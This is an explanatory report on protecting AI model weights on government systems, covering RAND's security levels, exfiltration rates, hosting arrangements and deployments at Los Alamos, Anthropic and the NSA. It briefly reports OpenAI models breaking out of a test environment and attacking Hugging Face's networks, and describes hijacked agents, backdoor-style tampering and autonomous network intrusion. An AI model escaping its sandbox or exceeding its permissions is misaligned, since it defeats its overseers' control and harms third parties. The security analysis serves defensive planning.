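# Securing Sensitive AI Systems and Model Weights on Government Infrastructure

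## What are model weights, and in what ways can a government host them?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text. Training gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. The finished weights are stored in a set of files that contain nearly all of the model's capabilities, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without the developer's limits or monitoring.

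That company, the developer, normally keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access to the model's answers. This is often not enough for governments, because some of their data is too sensitive to send to an ordinary commercial data centre and some of their networks have no link to the public internet. In those cases, a copy of the weights has to be stored where the data is, on a system that the government owns or that a contractor runs for it. The copy is only as safe as that system. Most of the public evidence on how safe such systems are comes from the United States.

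### Size, and why a theft is permanent

Developers of closed models, which customers can reach only through an interface, seldom publish file sizes, but open-weight models, which anyone may download, give a fair idea of how large the files are. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). The programmer Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. At 16 bits per number, a common format, the files would take up 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot ships them in a compressed format that uses roughly four bits per number, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. At four bits each, the parameters would take up 1.4 terabytes. Scaling factors and a few parts stored at higher precision probably account for the remaining 0.16 terabytes.

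The large size of model weights gives some protection against theft. RAND (2024), the US research organisation whose five security levels for weights are now a common benchmark, assumed that the size of frontier models (the most capable of their day) makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. Size does slow a thief who must send the files over a network, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can remove much of that protection. Size does little to stop someone in the server room, because a pocket-sized drive can hold 1.5 terabytes.

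A developer can do nothing to a copy of its weights on somebody else's disk, whereas after most data breaches the victim can limit the damage, for example by changing passwords or reissuing bank cards. While a model is available only through the developer's interface, the developer can log requests, refuse some of them and close the accounts of people who abuse it. It has none of that control over a copy that has left its systems. The copy will still tend to refuse dangerous requests, because training put that behavior into the weights, but a thief can remove it with further training.

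A thief who has the files needs little else to use a model. RAND listed the computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. It estimated the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), against reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Models have grown since. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, which is too many for hobbyists but within reach of a state or a criminal group that can rent servers. RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The main limit on the damage is that a stolen model loses value as better ones appear.

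### Four harms

When people discuss the security of model weights, they are usually worried about theft, or exfiltration (copying data out of a system without permission). RAND's study covers only theft and leaves out the integrity of the model. A government that hosts a model has three other things to worry about.

An attacker who can write to the weight files, or to the software around them, can tamper with the model's behavior, for instance by making it work normally until a certain phrase appears and then give a wrong answer. Tampering doesn't require moving large files out of the facility, so monitoring outgoing traffic wouldn't detect it. A routine comparison of digital fingerprints will expose an altered file, and the damage can be reversed once someone notices because the developer still has a clean original. But the comparison doesn't help if the attacker corrupted the training data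 before anyone took the fingerprint.

The government can also lose its own secrets. Prompts and logs can reveal what an agency is looking into, even when the answers are unremarkable. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data, can expose more, because models can memorise parts of their training data and repeat them later. Someone who steals the weights of a model trained on secret files may therefore also obtain some of the secrets. The US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has been planning secure sites where companies would train copies of their models on classified material such as surveillance reports, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which drew on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Before then, models had read such material but had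 not been trained on it. The department would keep ownership of the data and would first run trials on unclassified data such as commercial satellite images. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 officials were describing early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use.

The remaining harm is misuse of a model that can act on a government network. Many current systems are agents that read email, run commands and change files with little supervision. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to company machines. An insider with no special privileges asks it to apply a patch and clean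 up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to. An outsider who takes over an agent gains its legitimate access, and the resulting activity looks routine in the records. Neither kind of misuse requires access to the weights. The agencies advised organisations to use such agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but defence ministries have much less cautious uses in mind.

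An agency can face some of these harms without the others. RAND pointed out that nobody gains by guarding one copy of a model that is already public. An agency that downloads Kimi K3, an open-weight model, therefore has no secret weights to protect, but it can still suffer tampering, leaks of its prompts and a hijacked agent. If it then fine-tunes the model on confidential files, the new weights are worth stealing.

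### The rules

American rules for government computers predate large language models, and they protect government information wherever it is stored. The main statute is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA). It requires every federal agency to run a security programme for its systems, including those "provided or managed by another agency, contractor, or other source", as the Federal Reserve's inspector general (OIG) puts it. An agency therefore still has this legal duty when it rents a cloud. Each year the agency's inspector general, who is an internal but independent auditor, or an outside auditor must judge whether the programme works. They use metrics such as the *FY 2025 IG FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), which the White House budget office (OMB) and the council of inspectors general (CIGIE) wrote together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which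 works for Congress, also audits agencies.

Agencies take their detailed security requirements from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It lists more than a thousand security controls and refinements, on matters such as who may log in, what the system records and how staff respond to a break-in. An agency rates each system as low, moderate or high impact and starts with the matching set of controls. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information on their own machines must follow a shorter NIST document, SP 800-171, under the terms of their contracts.

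The ratings mainly measure how much a breach would harm the agency, its property and the people whose data it holds. An agency that used a frontier model to summarise public comments could in good faith rate the system low or moderate, even though a thief would want the weights far more than the comments.

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, reviews commercial cloud services before federal agencies rely on them; the cloud company usually pays a third-party assessor to do the checking. The programme long used the same three impact levels, but rules that took effect in July 2026 replace them with certification classes. Class A is an entry tier, B updates Low and C replaces Moderate (FedRAMP, 2026), while D corresponds to High, according to Mondaq's *Leveling Up*. FedRAMP planned to pilot Class D in late 2026 and offer it formally in early 2027. Older certifications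 stay active until at least the end of 2028, so both sets of terms will remain in use. With either type of certification, each agency still has to rate its own system and decide whether to use the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* calls it a long-standing confusion to believe that FedRAMP approval accepts the risk on behalf of the whole federal government.

Classification is a separate system, in which US officials mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage its disclosure would do to national security. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is a further restriction on intelligence, and a person needs both a clearance and specific approval for each compartment. TS/SCI combines Top Secret with SCI and covers the most closely held intelligence. A network's rating depends on the data it handles, and the government may classify only information that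 it owns, produces or controls. A developer's commercial weights therefore do not become classified just because they are stored on a classified network.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world. Large classified networks do not have one, though people often assume that all classified systems do. These networks are separate from the public internet, but they connect many sites and thousands of users, and staff move data across the boundary with removable media or through special filtering equipment. This makes them much more exposed than a single isolated machine.

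Australia divides the work in much the same way. Its Information Security Manual lists security controls, as SP 800-53 does in the US. Assessors from IRAP, a government-endorsed scheme, check cloud services against the manual, and each agency then decides whether to accept the risk.

### Four hosting arrangements

Governments get access to a model in four main ways, which differ in who could steal or alter it and who would be watching for such attempts.

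| Arrangement | Who owns the machines | Who administers them | Who holds a copy of the weights | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access over the developer's interface | The developer or its cloud supplier | The same companies | The developer, on its own or rented machines | Firms the developer hires; FedRAMP, if the service has certification |
| Vendor-run cloud approved for government | A cloud company | The cloud company's staff | The cloud company as well as the developer | A third-party assessor and FedRAMP; the inspector general, for the agency's use of the service |
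| Vendor-run classified cloud | Usually a cloud company | Cleared staff of the vendor | The cloud operator as well as the developer | The defence or intelligence agency that authorises the system; inspectors general with cleared staff |
| Government-owned site | The government | Officials or a contractor | The government as well as the developer | The inspector general and GAO |

In commercial hosting, the government uses the model through the developer's interface, and the model runs in the developer's own data centres or an ordinary commercial cloud. This creates no new copy of the weights, but the government sends its data outside its own systems. An inspector general can examine how officials use the service but normally has no access to the data centre that runs it.

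With a vendor-run government cloud, the developer gives a copy of the weights to another company, as happens with Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that Amazon runs each developer's models in accounts the developer cannot enter and does not share customers' prompts with the developer. However, AWS's *Data retention* states that certain models are available only to customers who let Amazon keep their data and share it with the developer. Both pages describe Bedrock in general, and its government regions may differ.

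"The cloud company's staff" can also include people a buyer would not expect. ProPublica found that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems, which held the most sensitive data below the classified level. The engineers had no direct access. They gave instructions to "digital escorts" in the United States, who pasted in the commands. The escorts held clearances but often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Microsoft said that the escorts had specific training and that the government had approved the arrangement, and a former Microsoft vice president called the remaining risk minimal because of safeguards such as audit logs. ProPublica reported no sabotage. Still, a former Microsoft engineer acknowledged that an escort would not recognise a malicious script with a harmless name, and an attacker could use such a script to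 tamper with a model as well as a server.

A vendor-run classified cloud keeps the same division of labour on a secret network and limits the work to people with clearances. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes one such deployment. OpenAI says that it runs and updates the safety filters itself, that its cleared engineers stay involved, and that it will not put models on "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field. It says this last limit is meant to keep the models out of autonomous weapons, but the limit also means fewer copies to guard. These details come from OpenAI's own account of the contract, from which it has published extracts.

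At a government-owned site, the government stores the model weights on its own disks, though a contractor may run the machines. For example, the Department of Energy owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, where OpenAI models run on a federal supercomputer, but a contractor operates the lab. FedRAMP does not apply because there is no commercial cloud service to certify. If the site has an air gap, the developer cannot watch for misuse or update a filter from outside, so this work is not done unless the government does it.

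Government hosting of model weights can usefully be divided into two kinds. Civilian government hosting uses unclassified systems that a public body owns or a contractor runs for it. National-security hosting uses classified networks, whoever owns the machines. Ownership doesn't determine secrecy, since a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own unclassified servers to sort correspondence, while a private company's data centre can hold Top Secret intelligence. Moving a model from one kind of hosting to the other changes the clearances its administrators need and how much of any audit the public will see.

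## How well would model weights have to be protected?

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which groups attackers by their resources and describes the protection a model would need against each group. RAND wrote the report for AI companies and left government action out of its scope. But one of the five environments it considered was on-premises deployment, in which a separate organisation runs the model independently. A ministry or military command with its own copy of the weights fits that description.

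### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, including eight in senior security jobs. Another six were information-security specialists working on national security in government. The rest were security experts from industry, former AI company staff and specialists in insider threats.

With help from experts, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or steps that bring a thief closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and include stolen passwords, compromised suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Most have well-documented precedents. The researchers included a few others because several experts knew of secret cases, or because most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to appear.

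Attackers fall into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class includes everything the weaker ones can do.

| Class | Who it covers | Resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
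| OC4 | Leading state hackers on routine work | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state help such as legal cover |
| OC5 | The most capable states on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

The experts then scored each class on each attack. A score of 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success, and a 5 means more than 80 percent. A few of the scores in RAND's table give an idea of the range:

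| Attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff into giving access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a zero-day (a flaw unknown to the software's maker) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching an air-gapped network digitally | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security, and an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of stealing a well-guarded model. The scores are also informed opinion rather than measurement. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND described the results as a rough centre of opinion. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about state attackers, which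 matter most to a government.

### The five security levels

Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection that would probably stop the attacker class with the same number. RAND listed the measures it estimated to be the minimum for each level, and each list includes all the measures for lower levels.

An organisation roughly reaches SL1 by using a reputable cloud provider, two-step login and regular updates. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, not laptops, and an outside firm tests the defences. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although these are among the biggest risks at that level.

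SL3 does cover them. Staff no longer read the weight files directly but work with the model through an interface that makes copying hard. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, and at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The organisation needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of its workforce, whichever is larger.

At SL4, the weights are stored on machines that are physically separate from everything else, in an area where nobody may bring a phone or a USB stick. The security team grows to about 100 and includes people who can find zero-days. It can veto decisions that would weaken security, even if they matter commercially. SL4 adds confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a processor works on it, so that even the machine's operator can't read the weights. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was a good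 next step, though it was not ready for production use in 2024.

SL5 allows the weights to be stored either on a completely isolated network with armed guards, where nobody works alone, or in a sealed, tamper-proof device that can run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND expected models in everyday use, including those on other organisations' premises, to run on such devices, but it knew of none that existed.

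The sealed device would suit a government site particularly well. At SL4 and above, third parties must never have access to the weights. Taken literally, that rules out giving a copy to a site whose own administrators can open the files. A less protected second copy also makes the weights easier to steal. If a developer reaches SL4 and the government site reaches only SL2, a thief would do better to target the government site.

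A closed frontier model seems to need at least SL4, because the likely thieves include foreign intelligence services, though RAND did not say which level any particular model needs. SL4 is only supposed to stop "most" of those services' standard operations, and a state that can mount more than 100 a year can keep trying after some fail. A government would need SL5 if it expected a leading state to make stealing the model a top priority.

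### What government standards contribute

Several of the measures are existing US government standards, which makes it tempting to treat a certificate as proof of a level. The most frequent is zero trust, a design in which the system checks every user, device and request each time, and being inside the network earns no trust. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a zero trust maturity model with four stages. RAND's levels move up through them:

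| Level | Zero trust stage | Other government standards | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Traditional | None | No set number |
| SL2 | Initial | NIST's framework for secure software development | No set number |
| SL3 | Advanced | NIST SP 800-171; later, level 3 of the Defense Department's certification for contractors (CMMC) | Two |
| SL4 | Optimal | FedRAMP High | Four |
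| SL5 | Optimal | Protection equivalent to that for TS/SCI | Eight |

Each of these standards is one item on a much longer list. SL4 adds about 40 measures to those of SL3, and FedRAMP High is one of them. A cloud service that has met FedRAMP High may still lack other measures on RAND's list, such as a dedicated machine for the weights, a cap on outgoing data and a security team with experience of foreign intelligence services. Federal rules may well allow an agency to rate a system that runs a frontier model as low or moderate, and an agency that did so would not meet even the FedRAMP item.

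The top level, SL5, also takes more than protection equivalent to TS/SCI, which is only one of its 17 additions. A model on a large classified network could sit in a building approved for the most sensitive intelligence and still fall short of SL5, because such networks are not completely isolated and the sealed devices SL5 calls for don't exist yet. RAND required the security measures but not formal accreditation, so a company could in principle reach SL5 without a government certificate.

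The independent layers in the last column are probably harder to achieve than any of the standards. A state attacker may hold several zero-days at once, so a layer counts only if the security team believes it would hold even if every other layer failed completely, and the failure of one layer in testing counts as a failure of the whole system.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker has a one-in-five chance of getting through any single layer of defense. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is one in 25, through four it is one in 625, and through eight it is about one in 390,000. The chance is much higher if the layers share a weakness. Four products that accept the same administrator account amount to one layer against anyone who steals that account.

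### How long a theft takes

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them out in about 4.4 hours over a connection of 1 gigabit per second, which is common in offices. The theft could be finished in one evening, after the administrators have gone home. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, which would give defenders much longer to notice.

This is why it helps to limit how much data can leave. In one of RAND's examples for SL3, researchers may send any code to the server that holds the weights, but the server returns at most 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying out 2 terabytes would take about 570 years. At SL4, the limit covers every connection out of the protected area and is built into the hardware, for instance with a low-bandwidth cable, so that an attacker who takes over the software can't raise it. RAND suggested a yearly total of around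 5 percent of the weights' size, but said the right figure needed more research. For a 2-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about 25 kilobits per second.

A language model can work under such a limit because its answers are mostly text, and the limit doesn't apply to incoming questions and updates. But 25 kilobits per second carries only about 500 words of uncompressed English a second, shared among everyone who uses the site. That would hardly affect a team of analysts, though it would slow a department with thousands of users and agents that write software all day. This difference may partly explain what RAND called a "heated debate" over output limits. Some experts thought the limits were extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive.

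A thief may not need the whole file, which supports the sceptics' view. Most models still work reasonably well at four bits per number, so a thief could shrink a 16-bit file to a quarter of its size. In a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, even 25 percent of the weights might carry dangerous capabilities. RAND therefore advised treating the weights as at most a tenth of their actual size, which cuts the 185 days to less than three weeks. The compression results of Brown and colleagues are another reason for caution.

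A thief can also copy the weights slowly. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so a state could easily spend half a year copying. A limit of 1 megabit per second would not stop such an intruder unless somebody was watching the traffic.

Limiting data transfers over the network doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the higher levels also ban personal devices, disable USB ports and require guards. At SL5, the limit on an isolated network is 50 gigabytes a month and covers everything that leaves, including discs and paper. A 2-terabyte model could still be taken out in full over 40 months. The main protections at that level are that several people must review and approve each item, and that no approved disc may hold more than a hundredth of the weights.

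### Is SL5 possible?

RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and ordinary industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not yet exist, and putting all the necessary protections in place would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed mostly on the details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including the most capable states, and others thought no system could ever seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. Some also insisted that no more than a few dozen people could safely have access to the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

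If the first group is right, a well-run government site could protect a frontier model at a tolerable cost, but if the second is right, no copy would be safe. The public evidence can't settle this, because it consists mostly of operations that somebody detected. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a reason to lean towards the pessimists, though outsiders can't check the claim.

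Later assessments have not been much more encouraging. In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps some SL4 measures at the most advanced. These were personal estimates, since the companies don't publish their levels. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that aims to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years, and said that goal was not on track.

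Thiergart also argued that SL5, unlike the lower levels, would need industry and government to work together, but doubted that the government's usual methods would transfer. Security clearances take too long for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens. Strictly compartmentalizing information would slow research too much. It was also unclear whether a model could still answer users at SL5 or whether the system would have to be closed completely. A government site would have less trouble with clearances, but it would be of little use if its models couldn't answer users.

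A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), deals with the techniques behind models rather than the weights. It kept both scales unchanged and found that the top two levels might need government support. The isolated buildings required at SL5 can take years to construct and accredit. At RAND's workshop, participants from traditional cybersecurity questioned whether shielded rooms and soundproofing were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly considered them essential. Few disputed that strong security was costly or that it was necessary against states, but participants disagreed about whether a given secret was worth the disruption.

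Work on the missing pieces has started. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first set of requirements, has a target date of 2028 or 2029. A government that places frontier weights on its own systems before then should assume that a leading state could steal them if it made doing so a top priority.

### What happens when AI makes attacks cheap

The attacker scale dates from a time when skilled attacks needed skilled people. The main evidence that this has changed comes from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its designers worked through the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately leave a way in. They then asked OpenAI's models to find one without human help.

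GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. The institute put the median cost at $168 in its post, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

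The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. No security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the institute had switched off the public version's safeguards against hacking. A real intruder would have to avoid detection and would need a model without those safeguards, which they could get, for example, by stealing the weights of a capable model.

Still, the cost is hard to reconcile with RAND's scores. An amateur in class OC1 has up to $1,000, enough for about six runs at the median cost. In 2024, RAND's experts gave that amateur the lowest possible score for finding and using a zero-day. They marked some attacks, including social engineering and password cracking, as likely to change very rapidly, but not zero-days. By May 2025, Thiergart could cite a case of somebody using OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core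 of the operating system that most servers run.

Cheap attacks also allow more attempts. RAND's scores are for a single operation, and it noted that the chance of a break-in rises with the number of tries. Suppose that each automated attempt on a well-defended site has a 2 percent chance of success. At $168 each, 50 attempts cost $8,400, within the budget of an OC2 attacker. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. In practice they would not be fully independent, and 50 noisy failures should alert a competent security team, unless nobody is monitoring the site closely.

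The classes still make sense if they describe what an attacker can do, but those abilities no longer correspond to a given budget or number of people. Someone with a few thousand dollars and an unrestricted model may now be able to carry out digital attacks that used to require a criminal group. An organisation that chose SL2 because it expected only opportunists should probably reconsider, even if it has the same enemies as before.

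AI has done less to make the other parts of a state operation easier. Getting an agent hired, bribing an administrator or tampering with a hardware shipment still takes people, time and a willingness to risk arrest. OC4 and OC5 attackers also have legal cover and can intercept communications, neither of which a model can provide. The gap between states and other attackers has therefore narrowed most on connected networks and least at sites that a thief must physically enter. This makes physical isolation and hardware limits on outgoing data more valuable than they were in 2024, relative to defences that rely on attackers not finding new software flaws.

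## Which powerful models already run on government systems?

The clearest public example of closed model weights on a government-owned machine is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons lab in New Mexico. Most other announced deployments either leave the weights with the developer or a cloud company, or use open-weight models.

### Los Alamos

In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on its Venado supercomputer. Venado would then move to a classified network, where Los Alamos would share it with researchers from two other weapons labs, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) that it would work with Microsoft on the deployment. For nuclear security work, OpenAI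 promised to review uses selectively and to have its researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative and armed guards carried the weights of the company's o3 model to the lab in locked metal briefcases, according to Keating (2026) in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article excerpted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Hand delivery keeps the files off every network during the journey. On 28 August the lab announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to a classified network "earlier this year". Keating dates the move to August. If that is right, the weights of one of the best models of the time may have spent about three months on a less restricted network.

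Much less is public about how the lab protects the files now. Neither its announcements nor those of OpenAI and NNSA (2025), the part of the Energy Department that oversees the weapons labs, explain whether the weights are encrypted, how many administrators can copy them or whether anything limits outgoing data. The protection may be strong, since a weapons lab has good reasons not to describe its defences, but outsiders can't place the site on RAND's scale. SL5 looks very unlikely, because staff of three labs share the machine and the sealed devices that RAND had in mind did not exist. Keating reports that demand was overwhelming from the start, which would also make a tight cap on output harder to tolerate.

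In *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (December 2025), OpenAI confirmed that its reasoning models were on Venado but did not name any newer than o3. If Los Alamos still runs o3, a thief would get a model several generations old. The prompts would probably be worth more than the model, since the lab planned to use Venado for subjects such as the ageing of plutonium. If the lab replaced o3 with a current model, the model would be worth more than the prompts, and its weights would have to be guarded during another delivery.

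### Government services that leave the weights with companies

Civilian agencies mostly use closed models as a service. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, both of which it operates itself, had received FedRAMP authorisation at the Moderate level. Its GPT-5.6 models became available to federal customers through these products in July, one day after the public release, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. All staff at the Department of Health and Human Services can use several of the models, including Sol, the most capable.

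Because OpenAI keeps the weights, the department's risks come from what its staff type into the models and anything they allow the models to do. The second risk is realistic, because a few weeks before the Nextgov/FCW report, Sol and other OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the networks of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

In Amazon's government cloud, by contrast, Amazon serves models that another company developed. On 24 August, AWS's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna now available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) announced that the two smaller GPT-5.6 models were available in both GovCloud regions. If Bedrock works there as it does elsewhere, Amazon runs them in accounts that OpenAI can't access, probably with at least one copy in each region. The announcement did not include Sol, the most valuable model in the family.

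The Defense Department followed a week later, approving an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). Use is likely to grow because GSA, the agency that negotiates many federal purchases, has agreed to a 27-month discount on ChatGPT models that was due to start in October.

Companies are building more computing capacity for classified work. CoreWeave, which rents processors to the biggest AI developers, plans to run its platform inside Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIFs), the sealed rooms where agencies store and analyse classified intelligence. Its partner, the defence contractor Leidos, will handle accreditation, secure architecture and cyber operations, Constantin (2026) reported in July in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*. A developer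 would still have to agree to place its weights there, and would then depend on CoreWeave to supply the platform and Leidos to defend it.

### Claude Gov and the supply-chain dispute

Claude Gov is a set of closed models that Anthropic offers to national security users. The Department of War has used it since March 2025 through platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

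Anthropic has no access to Claude after deployment and can't directly see how the department uses it. A monitor scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores. Anthropic can enforce its usage policy only through the contract. If somebody copied the weights, the company would presumably depend on the platform's operator to notice and report it. OpenAI, by contrast, says it runs and updates the safety filters in its own classified deployment.

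The government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In June 2025 it authorised Claude for FedRAMP High workloads and for the Defense Department's Impact Levels 4 and 5, which cover sensitive unclassified data. Those authorisations are evidence only about the unclassified service, so they don't show how a partner guards the weights on a classified platform.

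The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might spy on or sabotage its customer.

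The government said it feared that Anthropic could manipulate its models to undermine classified systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's original risk assessment relied on the claim that the company had a back door into deployed models. In the California case, it retreated from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The concession matters for other suppliers too, because if officials can't inspect a closed model well enough to rule out hidden behaviour, they have to trust whoever trained it. Cutting off the developer's access after delivery doesn't fix a flaw already in the weights.

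The courts reached opposite results under two procurement laws. In August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that one of the designations broke the law Hegseth had invoked. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

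Meanwhile, the department was preparing to move its classified work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent reported. Leaving a supplier creates a security task, because someone has to destroy every copy of the weights, including backups. Anthropic offered to help with the transition, but it has no remote access to check that the copies are gone.

### What the NSA can use

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US Defense Department's signals intelligence agency, used Anthropic's models despite the label. In April it was using Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic had withheld from general release, according to *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (Reuters, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the Axios report. By June, Anthropic engineers were reportedly showing NSA officials how to use Mythos and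 build applications for offensive operations (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*).

Parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 that same month because the administration had imposed export controls on Anthropic, which forced the company to pull back the model's release. The controls were unrelated to the supply-chain label. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that some analysts learned they would lose the model, though the NSA might still have been able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. The agency's red teams, which attack its own networks to find weaknesses, had obtained Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access scheme for cyber defenders. They lost it too, according to a US official cited by the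 Economist's defence editor. The administration later lifted the restrictions.

The interruption makes it likely that the affected analysts reached Mythos 5 through a service that Anthropic or a partner controlled. An agency with the weights on its own machines can keep running the model when the supplier withdraws it, although such an agency might also have switched off its copy to obey the order.

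In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told an intelligence conference, "We want access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that "access" could mean using a company's service, running a version inside a government environment, or receiving a model to test the security of classified networks. Running a version inside a government environment requires a government copy, unlike using a company's service. Kosiba did not disclose which models the NSA uses or whether any developer has given it an unreleased one.

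That last point matters because of a June executive order, which put the NSA in charge of classified tests to determine which models have hacking skills advanced enough for extra scrutiny. Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Developers can refuse to give access but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, according to Breaking Defense (2026). If they gave access by delivering weights, government systems would hold some of the industry's most valuable files when a thief would gain most from them. Giving access through the developers' own servers would avoid that.

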